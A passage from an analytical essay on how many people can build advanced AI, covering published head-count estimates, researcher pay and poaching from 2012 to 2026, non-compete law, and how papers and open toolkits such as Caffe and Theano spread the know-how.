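Tencent, the Chinese internet company, had put the world total at up to 300,000 in December 2017. Of these people, 200,000 already worked in industry and the rest were still studying, which probably explains why Bloomberg gave Tencent's figure as a range from 200,000 to 300,000. A press report quoted on Slashdot complained that the study gave little detail on its method. Chen, in *China's AI dreams stymied by shortage of talent*, cited the same study's much smaller estimate that fewer than 1,000 people could steer the direction of AI research and development.

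The largest count came a year later from Diffbot, a Silicon Valley company whose software collects facts from web pages. According to Xconomy's *Diffbot’s A.I. Engine Draws Global Map of Machine Learning Expertise*, the company found 720,325 people with machine-learning skills, although it left out other areas of AI.

| Date | Estimate by | Number of people | Who counts | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
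| January 2014 | Bengio | about 50 | deep-learning experts, including students | personal judgement |
| March 2014 | Lawrence | tens, in Britain alone | "true experts" | personal judgement |
| October 2017 | Element AI | under 10,000 | people able to do serious AI research | activity at conferences over seven years |
| December 2017 | Tencent | under 1,000 | people able to steer research | little explained |
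| December 2017 | Tencent | 200,000–300,000 | researchers and practitioners, without or with students | little explained |
| February 2018 | Element AI | about 5,000 | people publishing and presenting | conference records |
| February 2018 | Element AI | about 22,000 | people with doctorates and listed skills | LinkedIn search |
| February 2018 | Element AI | at most 90,000 | the same, without the date limit | LinkedIn search |
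| Late 2018 | Diffbot | 720,325 | anyone with machine-learning skills | automated reading of the web |

### Inventing, reproducing and applying

In *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce* (2019), Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold of Georgetown University argued that no single number could be correct, because an "AI expert" might be a scientist able to lead a laboratory team or a junior engineer able to carry out coding tasks. They thought Tencent and Diffbot had included people with only basic machine-learning skills, or just software skills, whereas Element AI was looking for people who could contribute to the latest research.

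Element AI (2020) counted 477,956 people working in AI, far more than it had in 2018, because it added engineering and other technical jobs. BetaKit reported that only 1 per cent of these people worked in research, while 38 per cent worked in engineering and 61 per cent on turning AI into products. One per cent is about 4,800 people, close to the 5,000 conference researchers counted in 2018.

Reproducing a published system is a third skill, between inventing methods and applying them. A team has to rebuild the system from its description and correct its own mistakes until the results match. Bengio's figure of fifty and Tencent's of 1,000 mostly cover people who invent methods, while the totals in the hundreds of thousands mostly cover people who apply them.

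A new project that aims to follow the leaders needs people who can reproduce large systems, and none of these surveys counted them. The closest figure is an Element AI estimate, quoted by Zwetsloot and colleagues, that about a quarter of the 22,000 researchers it identified, or some 5,500 people, knew the technology well enough to help teams take it from research to application. But putting a method into a product is different from training a very large model from scratch, and Element AI based its estimate on LinkedIn profiles.

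Most of the people who made these counts also had something to gain. Bloomberg noted that companies had more reason to hire Element AI if they believed they could not hire their own experts. Its chief executive, Jean-François Gagné, said in response that he wanted governments and universities to train more people, and that the shortage was slowing his own firm's growth. Tencent wrote its study with a recruitment website. Diffbot, which found the most people, was demonstrating a product that finds things on the web. Even Bengio had some interest in the matter, since companies had begun to give him grants as they realised they would run out of recruits.

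A widely repeated figure such as "fewer than 10,000" therefore deserves little more trust than an informed guess, though this doesn't mean that anyone made the numbers up.

### How much of the pool the companies held

Authorship records are a better guide to concentration than Norvig's range of 5 to 50 per cent for Google's share of the leading experts. Between 2006 and 2014, the share of deep-learning papers with at least one author from a company rose from about 0 to 40 per cent, according to Zwetsloot and colleagues. This shows how fast companies entered the field. But it overstates how many researchers they employed, because a paper by five professors and one Google engineer counts as a company paper. It also doesn't distinguish between one company hiring everyone and fifty companies hiring a few people each.

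The change affected some departments strongly. In 2017, six of the 20 professors in one University of Washington department were on full or partial leave to work in industry, and four well-known researchers had left Stanford or taken leave within a few years. Uber had hired 40 people from a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University in 2015, about a third of the centre's staff. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science there, was unworried, and told reporters that between five and fifteen people usually left for industry each year, on leave of up to four years, and that some came back. Slate chose all these examples for an article about departures, so they cannot be treated as typical of universities in general.

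More recent figures separate research from model-building. The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual collection of statistics on the field, attributes 11.5 per cent of AI publications in 2024 to industry and 68.1 per cent to universities, leaving out papers whose authors' employers are unknown. For 2025 it lists 95 "notable" models, which the research group Epoch AI selects by hand for technical advances, historical importance or heavy citation. Companies produced 87 of them on their own and universities produced one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together accounted for 42.

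If companies had hired away the researchers, their share of papers should be closer to their share of models. The comparison is imperfect because companies now leave much of their work unpublished, so paper counts understate how many researchers they employ. Still, universities that train no leading models employ a great many people who can do AI research, and a shortage of researchers is a poor explanation for why those universities train no such models.

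Migration of AI researchers and developers to the United States has also slowed, falling by 89 per cent between 2017 and 2025 according to Stanford HAI. This shrinks the supply of recruits for American projects, but may make it easier for projects in Toronto or Bangalore to keep people.

### How fast the pool grew

Growth is hard to measure from the head counts because the methods kept changing. Element AI found about 5,000 conference researchers in its 2018 survey and 22,400 conference authors in the next one. The field had not quadrupled in a year; Element AI (2019) covered 21 conferences, up from three in the earlier survey.

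The like-for-like increase was much smaller. According to VentureBeat (2019), there were 19 per cent more authors in 2018 than in 2017, and 36 per cent more than in 2015. This implies that about 16,500 people published at leading AI conferences in 2015, the year Altman wanted to hire many of the top fifty. Over roughly the same twelve months as the 19 per cent rise, the number of people describing themselves on LinkedIn as AI specialists grew by 66 per cent, to more than 36,000. Some of that growth surely came from people learning new skills, and some probably came from people rewriting their profiles.

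Counts of AI experts in Britain use definitions too different to show a trend. Lawrence put the number in the tens in 2014, Element AI's 2018 search found 1,861, and Stanford HAI gives 34,370 "top AI authors and inventors" for 2025. Together these figures would imply growth of several hundredfold in eleven years, but the last one comes from Zeki Data, a company that identifies talent for employers, and includes anyone with visible output such as papers, datasets or models. Zeki's figures for 21 countries, which do not include China, add up to about 523,000 people, of whom 220,520 are in the United States. Only 42 per cent of those in the United States have a doctorate, so a doctorate requirement like the one Element AI used in 2018 would remove more than half of them.

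Publication counts avoid some of this trouble because they use the same method every year. In Stanford HAI's data, AI papers rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024. A narrower count by Dongbi Data, a Chinese firm, rose from 4,421 papers in 2015 to 17,074 in 2023, then fell to 14,786 in 2024, according to zhangxinyue (2025). The two counts differ on the latest year, but both grew roughly two and a half to three and a half times over about a decade. That growth may reflect more papers per researcher rather than more researchers.

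The supply of new doctorates has risen more slowly. According to Stark Insider (2026), which summarises the same Stanford report, the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22 per cent between 2022 and 2024, and these graduates were heading for universities rather than companies. NeurIPS, the renamed conference that Lawrence had called relatively small, drew 26,380 people in 2025, including online attendees.

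### Two estimates and the ceiling

Element AI's LinkedIn search found 22,000 researchers, of whom 3,000, or about 14 per cent, were looking for work. That gives a rough estimate of the share of researchers free to move, which is one of the factors that limit how many new projects could be staffed. The true share is probably higher, because many people who aren't looking would accept a good offer.

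Suppose again that a project needs ten people. With Tencent's figure of 1,000 people able to steer research, about 136 are available, enough for 13 new projects. With Element AI's figure of 22,000, 3,000 are available, enough for 300 projects. A pool of about 220 people would be enough for only three.

Part of that jump is illusory, because ten people from Element AI's list could not do the work of ten of the people Tencent had in mind. A project staffed from that list might need a hundred people, so the 22,000 would support 30 new projects rather than 300. DeepMind employed both sorts in 2014, since the dozen experts Bengio counted there were part of a staff of about fifty. The formula works only if the pool and the requirement are defined by the same standard, and the published head counts supply only the pool.

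### Altman's many thousands

In August 2025, Sam Altman told CNBC that the AI companies competing for talent were betting that a "medium-sized handful of people" would find the remaining ideas needed for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*). But he thought the number of people who could do such work was "much bigger than people think". He said OpenAI could probably find many thousands of them, and that there were probably tens or hundreds of thousands in the world. He added that some companies had decided to pursue "a few shiny names".

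Others in the industry gave much lower figures. In a Reuters article carried by the Gulf Times three months earlier, eight people gave estimates for the elite group that ranged from a few dozen to around a thousand. The following May, Mealha (2026) wrote in *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes* that perhaps only a few hundred people could currently build leading AI systems at scale, but gave no source.

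The low figures and Altman's may both be right, because recruiters were describing people who had already proved themselves, while he was describing people who could do so. His claim is more surprising because it concerns the ability to make discoveries. If he is right, even the ability to lead the field is fairly common, so the ability to enter it probably isn't rare.

Altman had reasons to play down scarcity. In June he had said that Meta was making his staff enormous offers. Saying publicly that thousands of others could do their jobs makes each departure look less serious and weakens the bargaining position of those who stay. Reuters had spoken to people involved in recruiting AI researchers, and any who make their living that way have the opposite incentive. Mealha, who was introducing profiles of five stars in the field, also had a reason to emphasize scarcity.

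Altman has not been consistent either. Ten years after he proposed to hire from the "top ~50", he dismissed the same approach when a rival took it. In late 2023 he had posted admiringly about researchers who were worth 10,000 ordinary engineers. He could believe that and still think thousands of unknowns might turn out to be like them, but a gap in ability that large would make any head count nearly useless, since a head count gives everyone the same weight. His guess is worth something because he has presumably seen more applications and trial hires than almost anyone, but he offered no evidence for it.

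### The people nobody counted

All the head counts leave out people who could have done the work but never got the chance. Doctoral applications are one of the few records of such people. Zwetsloot and colleagues report that applications to Berkeley's doctoral programme in electrical engineering and computer science rose from 341 in 2008 to more than 2,500 in 2017, while the yearly intake rose from 10 to 38. If one in ten of those rejected in 2017 were as able as those admitted, a figure invented for illustration, Berkeley turned away about 250 capable people that year. Some of them will have studied elsewhere, but the total number of computer science PhD students in the United States stayed almost flat between 2007 and 2017, so other universities cannot have made room for most of them.

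Companies had reason not to ease the shortage by training engineers in AI, because rivals might soon hire them away. Google and Facebook ran internal courses anyway.

The problem is worse for the people who build the largest models, because they can learn the work only at the few organisations with enough computers. The number of people with that experience therefore depends heavily on how many jobs those organisations have offered. Mealha's figure of a few hundred may be close to the number of people who have held such jobs, but if so, using it to explain why there are so few of these organisations would be circular.

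Later hiring suggests that the early counts left out people from other fields who could do the work. Zeki Data found that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been hiring theoretical physicists, and that other AI companies had hired people from quantum computing. Sébastien Bubeck, who moved from Microsoft to OpenAI in 2024, told Reuters that his team included mathematicians who would not have entered AI without its recent progress. A survey of AI specialists in 2015 would have missed most of these hires.

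These success stories leave out the physicists who tried and got nowhere. To learn how common the ability is, a laboratory would have to take able outsiders more or less at random, give them the same machines and colleagues as its own staff, and see how many kept up. Laboratories instead choose their recruits as carefully as they can, so the question remains open.

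## Pay, poaching and acquisitions

What an employer will pay an AI researcher depends both on how hard the employer thinks that person would be to replace and on how much money their work affects. The large sums employers have paid since 2013 are therefore weaker evidence that very few people could build advanced AI than commentators often claim.

### Buying companies for their staff

Late in 2012, soon after their success in the ImageNet contest, Geoffrey Hinton, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever auctioned their new company, DNNresearch. It consisted of the three of them and had no product. According to the journalist Cade Metz, Google, Microsoft, Baidu and the still tiny DeepMind bid by email. Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million because he wanted to work at Google. The price came to nearly $15 million a person, and the bidders might have gone higher.

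The price of DeepMind is less certain. The Economist's *Million-dollar babies* (2016) gave a rumoured price of around $600 million, well above the $400 million or so reported at the time. Confusion between currencies may explain part of the gap, since £400 million was then worth about $650 million. DeepMind had a staff of about 50, so the price per employee was between $8 million and $12 million. Yoshua Bengio counted a dozen deep-learning experts there and thought they were the main reason for the purchase. If they were all that Google wanted, it paid $33 million to $50 million for each of them, but DeepMind's other staff and its game-playing software were presumably worth something too.

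In 2015 Uber hired staff from Carnegie Mellon's robotics centre, where it had earlier promised to fund research. This was cheaper than buying a company. The Economist reported that technology companies spent some $8.5 billion on AI deals in 2015, four times as much as in 2010. Much of this money bought working businesses, so the total is a poor measure of what companies paid for talent.

In the best-known comparison of the period, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, likened the cost of a top deep-learning expert to that of a top quarterback prospect in American football. The comparison may be more apt than he intended, because the price of quarterback prospects can rise without good quarterbacks becoming rarer. The National Football League limits what its teams can pay newcomers, and the limit rises with the league's revenue, so prospects become more expensive as television companies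 pay more for the games.

### Salaries at OpenAI and DeepMind

Greg Brockman's email to Elon Musk of February 2016, in which he asked how high to bid, is unusually specific about what individual researchers could earn. He listed these figures:

- John Schulman had an offer from DeepMind worth $250,000 a year in total, and thought he could easily get $300,000.
- Wojciech Zaremba had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, but no letter.
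- Andrew Tulloch was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in shares.
- Ian Goodfellow was earning $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares at Google.
- Apple was offering people $550,000 in cash, presumably with shares on top. Brockman doubted that anyone good was accepting.

Schulman and Zaremba were both founding members of OpenAI near the start of their careers, yet one had an offer four or five times as large as the other's. The difference probably had more to do with the two employers than with the two men. It also shows that a single offer is not a reliable guide to the market price.

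OpenAI's standard offer to new staff was a salary of $175,000 and a yearly bonus of $125,000, which they could take in shares of Y Combinator, Altman's investment firm. Members of the founding team had salaries of $275,000 plus some of those shares, after OpenAI raised their pay by $100,000 the day after the launch to help fend off DeepMind's counteroffers. Most of the people OpenAI wanted could earn more elsewhere. Tulloch was close to accepting but worried about the pay cut, and he stayed at Facebook.

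Goodfellow did join. OpenAI was a charity and had to disclose its highest salaries, and its tax return shows that it paid him more than $800,000 in 2016, although he arrived only in March. It paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million, and he said he had turned down several times as much. OpenAI spent about $11 million that year, including more than $7 million on staff, and over a third of the staff spending went to these two men. It had started with a nearly flat pay scale but abandoned it for the people its rivals most wanted.

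DeepMind's accounts for the same year record staff costs of about $138 million for some 400 employees, an average of $345,000. That average covers everyone from the founders to the office managers, and staff costs usually include taxes and pensions as well as salaries. Even so, it is far above academic pay. When Bengio explained to MIT Technology Review why he had stayed at his university, he said he did not think earning ten times more would make him happier.

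### Meta's offers in 2025

The second hiring war began in mid-2025. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had fallen behind in AI, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set out to recruit a new team himself. The sums reported from that summer are much larger than those from the first hiring war, and most are less reliable.

| Amount | What it was for | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| $14.3 billion | a stake in Scale, a company that prepares training data, whose chief executive Alexandr Wang joined Meta | confirmed |
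| $100 million signing bonuses, and more than that in yearly pay | offers to OpenAI staff | claimed by Sam Altman, disputed by Meta |
| about $250 million over four years | Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher | reported in the press |
| up to $1.5 billion | an offer to Andrew Tulloch, which he refused | reported in the press, disputed by Meta |
| undisclosed | Tulloch's pay when he joined Meta a few months later | unknown |

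The confirmed figure is the least useful for judging what a researcher is worth, because Meta got nearly half of an operating business for its money. Ma reports that Altman's claim covered "a lot of people" on his team. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few very senior recruits had received anything of the kind. Lucas Beyer, who left OpenAI for Meta, publicly denied that he and his colleagues had received $100 million for signing. These accounts are compatible if Meta offered a few people enormous packages spread over several years and Altman described them in the most alarming way.

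The $1.5 billion figure was an upper limit. According to 杨 (2026), in *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职*, a Chinese summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, the package would have reached that value only with the highest possible bonuses and exceptional growth in Meta's share price. A Meta spokesman called the description of the offer inaccurate and ridiculous. Reporters also had little reason to write about ordinary offers, so we can learn almost nothing about a typical offer from the published figures.

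### How budgets raise pay

Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on compute, and one researcher can make that spending 1 per cent more productive, perhaps by finding a way to train the same model with slightly less calculation. The improvement is worth about $100 million a year to the company. At a company that spends $10 million, the same improvement is worth about $100,000. Pay can therefore rise a thousandfold because budgets grew, even if the number of people who can do the work stays the same.

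Actual compute budgets have grown by about that much. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, so a 1 per cent improvement would have saved it $79,000. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic used at least $5.93 billion of compute for training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a 1 per cent improvement would save nearly $120 million a year.

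Scarcity still matters, because an employer has no reason to pay $100 million to one person if somebody cheaper would do almost as well. If the star improves productivity by a fraction *g* and the best available replacement by *r*, then on a compute budget *B* the star is worth

extra value = (*g* − *r*) × *B*

more than the replacement. The table below assumes that the star achieves 1 per cent and the replacement 0.9 per cent.

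| Yearly compute budget | Value of the star's improvement | Extra value compared with the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $1 million |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $10 million |

If thousands of people could achieve the full 1 per cent, hiring any particular one of them would add no extra value, whatever the budget. Very high pay is therefore evidence that employers believe good substitutes are hard to find. But the gap in ability between a researcher and the substitutes can be tiny, and a rise in pay is not evidence that the gap has widened. To earn that much, the researcher also needs a second employer with a large budget, because the first only has to beat the next-best offer.

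Tulloch's career is close to a test of this. He earned $800,000 a year in 2016. The offer he refused in 2025 reportedly covered at least six years, so it was worth at most about $250 million a year, roughly 300 times as much. In between, he had gained nine years of experience, some of it at OpenAI, and co-founded a laboratory, but it is hard to believe that this made him 300 times better at research. Most of the increase must have come from the money Meta was about to spend on compute and its anxiety about having fallen behind. In his CNBC interview, Altman also cited spending on compute as a reason the market might stay as it was.

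Anthropic's IPO filing allows a rougher check across a whole company. Stock-based pay rose almost eightfold, from $286 million in the first half of 2025 to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Compute and infrastructure costs rose nearly fourfold over the same period, from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*.

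The comparison is consistent with the idea that pay follows compute budgets after adjustment for growth in staff. The revenue figures in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* imply that Anthropic had around 5,300 employees in the latest year and perhaps 2,000 the year before. Share-based pay per employee therefore roughly tripled, growing slightly less than compute.

I would not rely heavily on that match, because the totals include sales staff and lawyers, and Anthropic's accounts did not yet include most of the shares it has promised. These unrecorded awards total $26.8 billion, about $5 million per employee.

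### What employers are paying for

A company may make a researcher a large offer because they have rare ability, know a rival's methods, or have a reputation that attracts other researchers and investors. Only the first reason supports the view that few people could do the work.

Chinese companies seem to pay heavily for rivals' methods. *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on China's hiring war by the technology publication 智能涌现, describes employers as buying "recipes". A recipe covers how big to make a model, how to mix the training data, which order to train in and which tricks help. Laboratories work these things out through failed experiments, and one full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan, sometimes over 100 million (about $14 million). Knowledge that saves a new employer three failed experiments at 50 million yuan each is worth 150 million yuan, even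 if the recruit who brings it has no unusual talent.

The same report gives the example of Zhou Chang, who had worked at Alibaba on training models with both text and images. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, hired him in 2024 for a yearly package in the tens of millions of yuan, and he soon helped it make a breakthrough in the same area. Rare ability and methods he brought from Alibaba would explain his success equally well. Group moves are stronger evidence that methods matter, because a company that hires thirty people from one rival team probably wants the way that team works. Nearly 70 technical staff left ByteDance's main model team in a year and about 30 of them went to Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Tech星球's *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026), the Chinese article behind that account, reports that they filled gaps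 in Tencent's training engineering and its systems for handling images.

A researcher's fame has its own value because it can attract colleagues and investors. Hinton's students came to Google with him. Many investors approached Liu Yu, a former research director at the Chinese company SenseTime, when he left to start a firm, and he turned most of them away without a meeting.

The motives for hiring a researcher overlap. Noam Shazeer helped write the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and later became one of the leaders of Google's Gemini models. In June 2026 he left for OpenAI, which put him in charge of research on model design, according to Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*. OpenAI gained a gifted researcher who knew how its main rival built its models, while it was preparing to sell shares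 to the public. Outsiders can't tell how much it paid for his ability, for his knowledge of Google's models, and for any appeal the hire had to investors.

### Researchers who did not stay

Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI, and in 2024 Google reportedly spent $2.7 billion to bring him back with some of his researchers. That sum also bought a licence to Character.AI's technology, so it was not the price of hiring Shazeer alone. Google did get real work from him, but Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* notes that he stayed for less than two years.

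John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic the same week Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI, according to Southern (2026), *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*. Shazeer had led Gemini with Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*. Dean left in August to start a company, so Google lost two of Gemini's three leaders within about two months.

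Tulloch left Meta after less than a year. In *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, Albergotti (2026), citing a single unnamed source, reported that he was leaving and had waited until Meta launched its new models and assistant. The next day, according to 杨, Tulloch told colleagues himself that he was leaving, but did not say where he would go.

These departures are evidence about the share of researchers who are free to move. If even $2.7 billion holds a researcher for less than two years, employers cannot keep researchers off the market for long. The evidence is skewed, though, because researchers who stay do not make the news. Similarly, a recruiter told Tech星球 that ByteDance's many departures were mostly due to the size of its AI staff.

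### Whom the bidding shuts out

High pay makes it harder for newcomers with less money to hire researchers. Ten researchers at $1 million a year each would have cost $10 million in 2016, close to OpenAI's total spending that year. Ten at $50 million each, well below the largest figures reported for Meta, would cost $500 million. A charity with OpenAI's original budget could not hire equally prominent researchers today if it had to match such offers.

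A laboratory might not have to match the highest pay offers to recruit researchers. OpenAI hired most of its founding team for less than they could have earned elsewhere, and money is still only part of the attraction. 世界新聞網's *中企在美搶AI頂尖人才 開出薪水「高50%」*, a Chinese-language summary of reporting by Rest of World, reports that ByteDance's model team tries to offer 50 per cent more than OpenAI or Anthropic when it competes with them for a researcher in the United States. Many still choose the American laboratories because they want to work on the most advanced models, and senior engineers at Meta may accept a more junior post to join Anthropic. Meta's offers in 2025 presumably included some compensation for joining a company that was behind.

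A serious developer does not need to pay all its staff star salaries, either. MiniMax, a Chinese company that trains its own large models, paid its staff an average of about $203,000 in 2025. OpenAI advertises base salaries of $250,000 to $445,000, not counting shares. The average doesn't show what MiniMax pays its best people, and living costs are lower in China, but the company's whole payroll was $84.3 million, less than the signing bonus Altman described.

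High pay also enlarges the pool of researchers over time. The Economist reported in 2016 that it was already drawing new students into the field, although Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon worried that companies might hire away the teachers those students needed. Students in China also have a strong incentive to enter the field. Doctoral interns in the most sought-after areas there now earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, according to 智能涌现, compared with an average of 10,000 yuan a month two years earlier.

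### Know-how and the freedom to leave

When a researcher changes employers, the new laboratory gains their know-how, and the old one keeps most of it because the colleagues who shared it are still there. Poaching therefore spreads unwritten skills even when the hiring company only wants to get ahead, and paying more for a rival's secrets makes them spread sooner. In job interviews, which 智能涌现 calls the most frequent source of leaks, applicants also describe how their current team does things.

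So far the copies have gone mainly to companies that were already competing. A recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews thinks only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford to invest heavily in training general models from scratch, and that fewer teams are trying. Another recruiter, speaking to 智能涌现, guessed that only 200 people in China could lead such training. An even split would give each company about 17, more than enough for projects that need ten.

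How fast know-how spreads also depends on employment law. Since 1872, California has refused to enforce most non-compete clauses, which bar people from working for a rival after they leave. A researcher can therefore resign from one San Francisco laboratory and start at another the next day. Trade-secret law still applies. Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, sued Uber over files that an engineer had taken with him, and Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. But a court can order someone to return files much more easily than it can stop them from using what they remember, such as which experiments failed.

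English courts will enforce a non-compete clause if they consider it reasonable, and DeepMind has used such clauses. Business Insider reported in 2025 that some DeepMind staff in London had to wait six months after leaving before working for a competitor, and that some senior researchers had to wait a year, on full pay. Nando de Freitas, who had moved from DeepMind to Microsoft, wrote publicly that DeepMind staff contacted him every week in despair about how to escape. Google said that its contracts were in line with the market and that it used non-competes selectively.

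A researcher who has to wait a year before joining a rival loses little ability, but the field changes so quickly that their knowledge of their former laboratory's methods can become nearly worthless. Such clauses therefore protect a laboratory's methods better than they protect its supply of talent. They are hardest on a start-up that needs its first few experts immediately, whereas a company the size of Microsoft can wait.

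## How publication and open tools spread the know-how

For most of the 2010s, the companies that bid against each other for researchers also shared much of what those researchers learned. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, and each released software that outsiders could use to build neural networks. By 2020, anyone who wanted to train a neural network could download much of the know-how that few people had in 2012.

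### Why companies gave their methods away

Bostrom traces this openness partly to the shortage of researchers. A researcher's reputation, and so their next job, depends on work that other people can see. Researchers therefore prefer employers who let them publish, and he thinks this preference is strongest among the most talented young researchers, who gain the most from showing what they can do. An employer who wants to hire them has a selfish reason to avoid trade secrecy.

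Sutskever gave the same reason in private. In his January 2016 reply about the dangers of open research, he added that sharing everything was right for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Two months later, Brockman drafted an answer for *Wired* magazine in which he said that giving research away was the best way to benefit the world. Both men may have been sincere, but Sutskever's remark is stronger evidence because he was not writing for the public.

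Apple's experience supports the same conclusion. It did not normally let its researchers publish, and Brockman had doubted that its large cash offers were attracting anyone good. In December 2016, Apple's new director of AI research told the NIPS conference that its staff would start publishing. The need to recruit is the most likely reason for the change, since Apple had plenty of money and a long habit of secrecy.

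If this account is right, researchers were scarce enough to insist on publishing, and what they published partly eased the shortage by helping other people learn to do the same work.

Companies also published because many of their researchers came from universities, where scientists expect one another to share findings. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the "communist norm". Its effect is hard to separate from Bostrom's argument, because researchers may want to publish out of duty or to advance their careers, and either way an employer has to let them only if they are hard to replace.

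A company can profit from giving something away if this raises demand for something else it sells. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. The draft terms, which came out in Musk's lawsuit, asked OpenAI to try Microsoft's free deep-learning toolkit, suggest improvements and "evangelize" it to other researchers. The stated goal was to attract a new generation of developers to Microsoft's cloud service. Musk wrote that the offer made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the demand. Still, Microsoft had been willing to give a large discount partly to get people to use a free product. Nvidia had an even clearer interest in free software that needs many graphics chips, because it sells them.

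A company may also give away what a rival sells. In 2022 Meta, formerly Facebook, released a language model comparable to GPT-3, which OpenAI was charging people to use. Meta's licence ruled out commercial use, so a business could not adopt the model to avoid paying OpenAI.

Recruitment is a better explanation for the release of papers than of software. A researcher can build a reputation with a paper alone, whereas a toolkit that strangers can use takes years of testing, documentation and answering questions. Two of the most widely used early toolkits also came from universities in Montreal and Berkeley, which were not in the bidding war for researchers.

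### From months of work to a download

Researchers increasingly posted papers online as preprints before a journal or conference had reviewed them. This let rivals read about a result months earlier, but the paper alone was often not enough to reproduce it. Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Caffe* that reproducing published results could take a researcher or engineer months. A short paper leaves out many small choices, and in those years authors only sometimes released the code that would have shown them.

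Yangqing Jia worked on Caffe as a graduate student at Berkeley. Its users described a network in a text file, layer by layer, and the software did the calculations. Moving the work from an ordinary processor to a graphics chip took one function call. Caffe also came with trained copies of well-known networks, including a version of the Toronto network that had won the ImageNet contest. It included the code and settings needed to train them again.

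Less than two years after the contest, a student could download the winning network. The trained networks were for academic and non-commercial use only, but a start-up could follow the recipe and train its own. Jia and colleagues compared Caffe, their own product, with five other toolkits and found that only Caffe offered both training on graphics chips and ready-trained networks, which is easy to check.

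### Derivatives without the algebra

Training corrects a network's weights using derivatives, which measure how much a small change in each weight would change the error. Researchers with a new network design often worked out the formulas for these derivatives on paper and then programmed them. Baydin and Pearlmutter (2014), in *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning*, describe this as laborious and error-prone. A mistake in the algebra, like a poor choice of settings, might show up only as a network that learned badly.

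Automatic differentiation leaves the algebra to the computer. The software breaks a calculation into elementary steps whose derivatives it already knows, then combines them. Baydin and Pearlmutter work through the example

y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂)

at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. The computer first works forwards and gets 0.693 for the logarithm, 10 for the product and −0.959 for the sine, so y is 11.652. It then works backwards from y:

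- The logarithm has the derivative 1/x₁, so it contributes 0.5 to the derivative for x₁.
- The product contributes 5 (the value of x₂) to the derivative for x₁, and 2 (the value of x₁) to the derivative for x₂.
- The sine enters with a minus sign, so it contributes −cos 5, or −0.284, to the derivative for x₂.

Adding these up gives 5.5 for x₁ and 1.716 for x₂. A single backward pass produces both derivatives, and one pass would also be enough for a network with millions of weights. Researchers used to have to redo the algebra and the program each time they changed the formula, but with automatic differentiation they only have to run the new formula.

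*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a free textbook, traces automatic differentiation back more than half a century. The backward pass that researchers already used to train networks is a special case of it, but most machine-learning researchers had made little use of the general method. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin and Pearlmutter, 2015) adds that researchers in machine learning and automatic differentiation had sometimes rediscovered each other's results. Some of the difficulty of deep learning in 2012 thus came from a lack of convenient tools rather than a shortage of gifted people.

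*Theano* (Al-Rfou, Alain and colleagues, 2016) describes a toolkit that had been in development in Montreal since 2008. A user wrote a formula in Python, and Theano found the derivatives and generated fast code for a graphics chip. It also rearranged formulas that would otherwise give inaccurate results because computers round numbers. An expert might have known to do this by hand, but Theano users got the benefit without having to know the problem existed.

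By 2016 Theano's user forum had more than 3,000 members, and about 250 developers had contributed code. There were five times as many contributors as deep-learning experts that Bengio, who helped write Theano, had counted worldwide two years earlier. Contributing to Theano did not make someone an expert in his sense, but evidently many more people were close to the work than he had counted as experts.

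Theano's development ended in 2017, according to *Unveiling the frontiers of deep learning* (2023). By then Google had released TensorFlow, and Facebook was backing PyTorch, a successor to a toolkit called Torch. Both ran on graphics chips and offered automatic differentiation, which saves users from having to calculate derivatives themselves, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* explains.

### One design and thousands of trained models

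In 2017 a group at Google that included Noam Shazeer published the transformer. Most earlier language networks processed a sentence one word at a time, whereas a transformer compares all the words with one another at once, which suits graphics chips. Google's researchers designed it for translation, but other teams soon found that parts of it worked for many language tasks, so they no longer needed to invent a new kind of network for each one. OpenAI used the half that generates text for GPT-2, its 2019 language model, so its best-known line of models began with a design that its chief rival had published.

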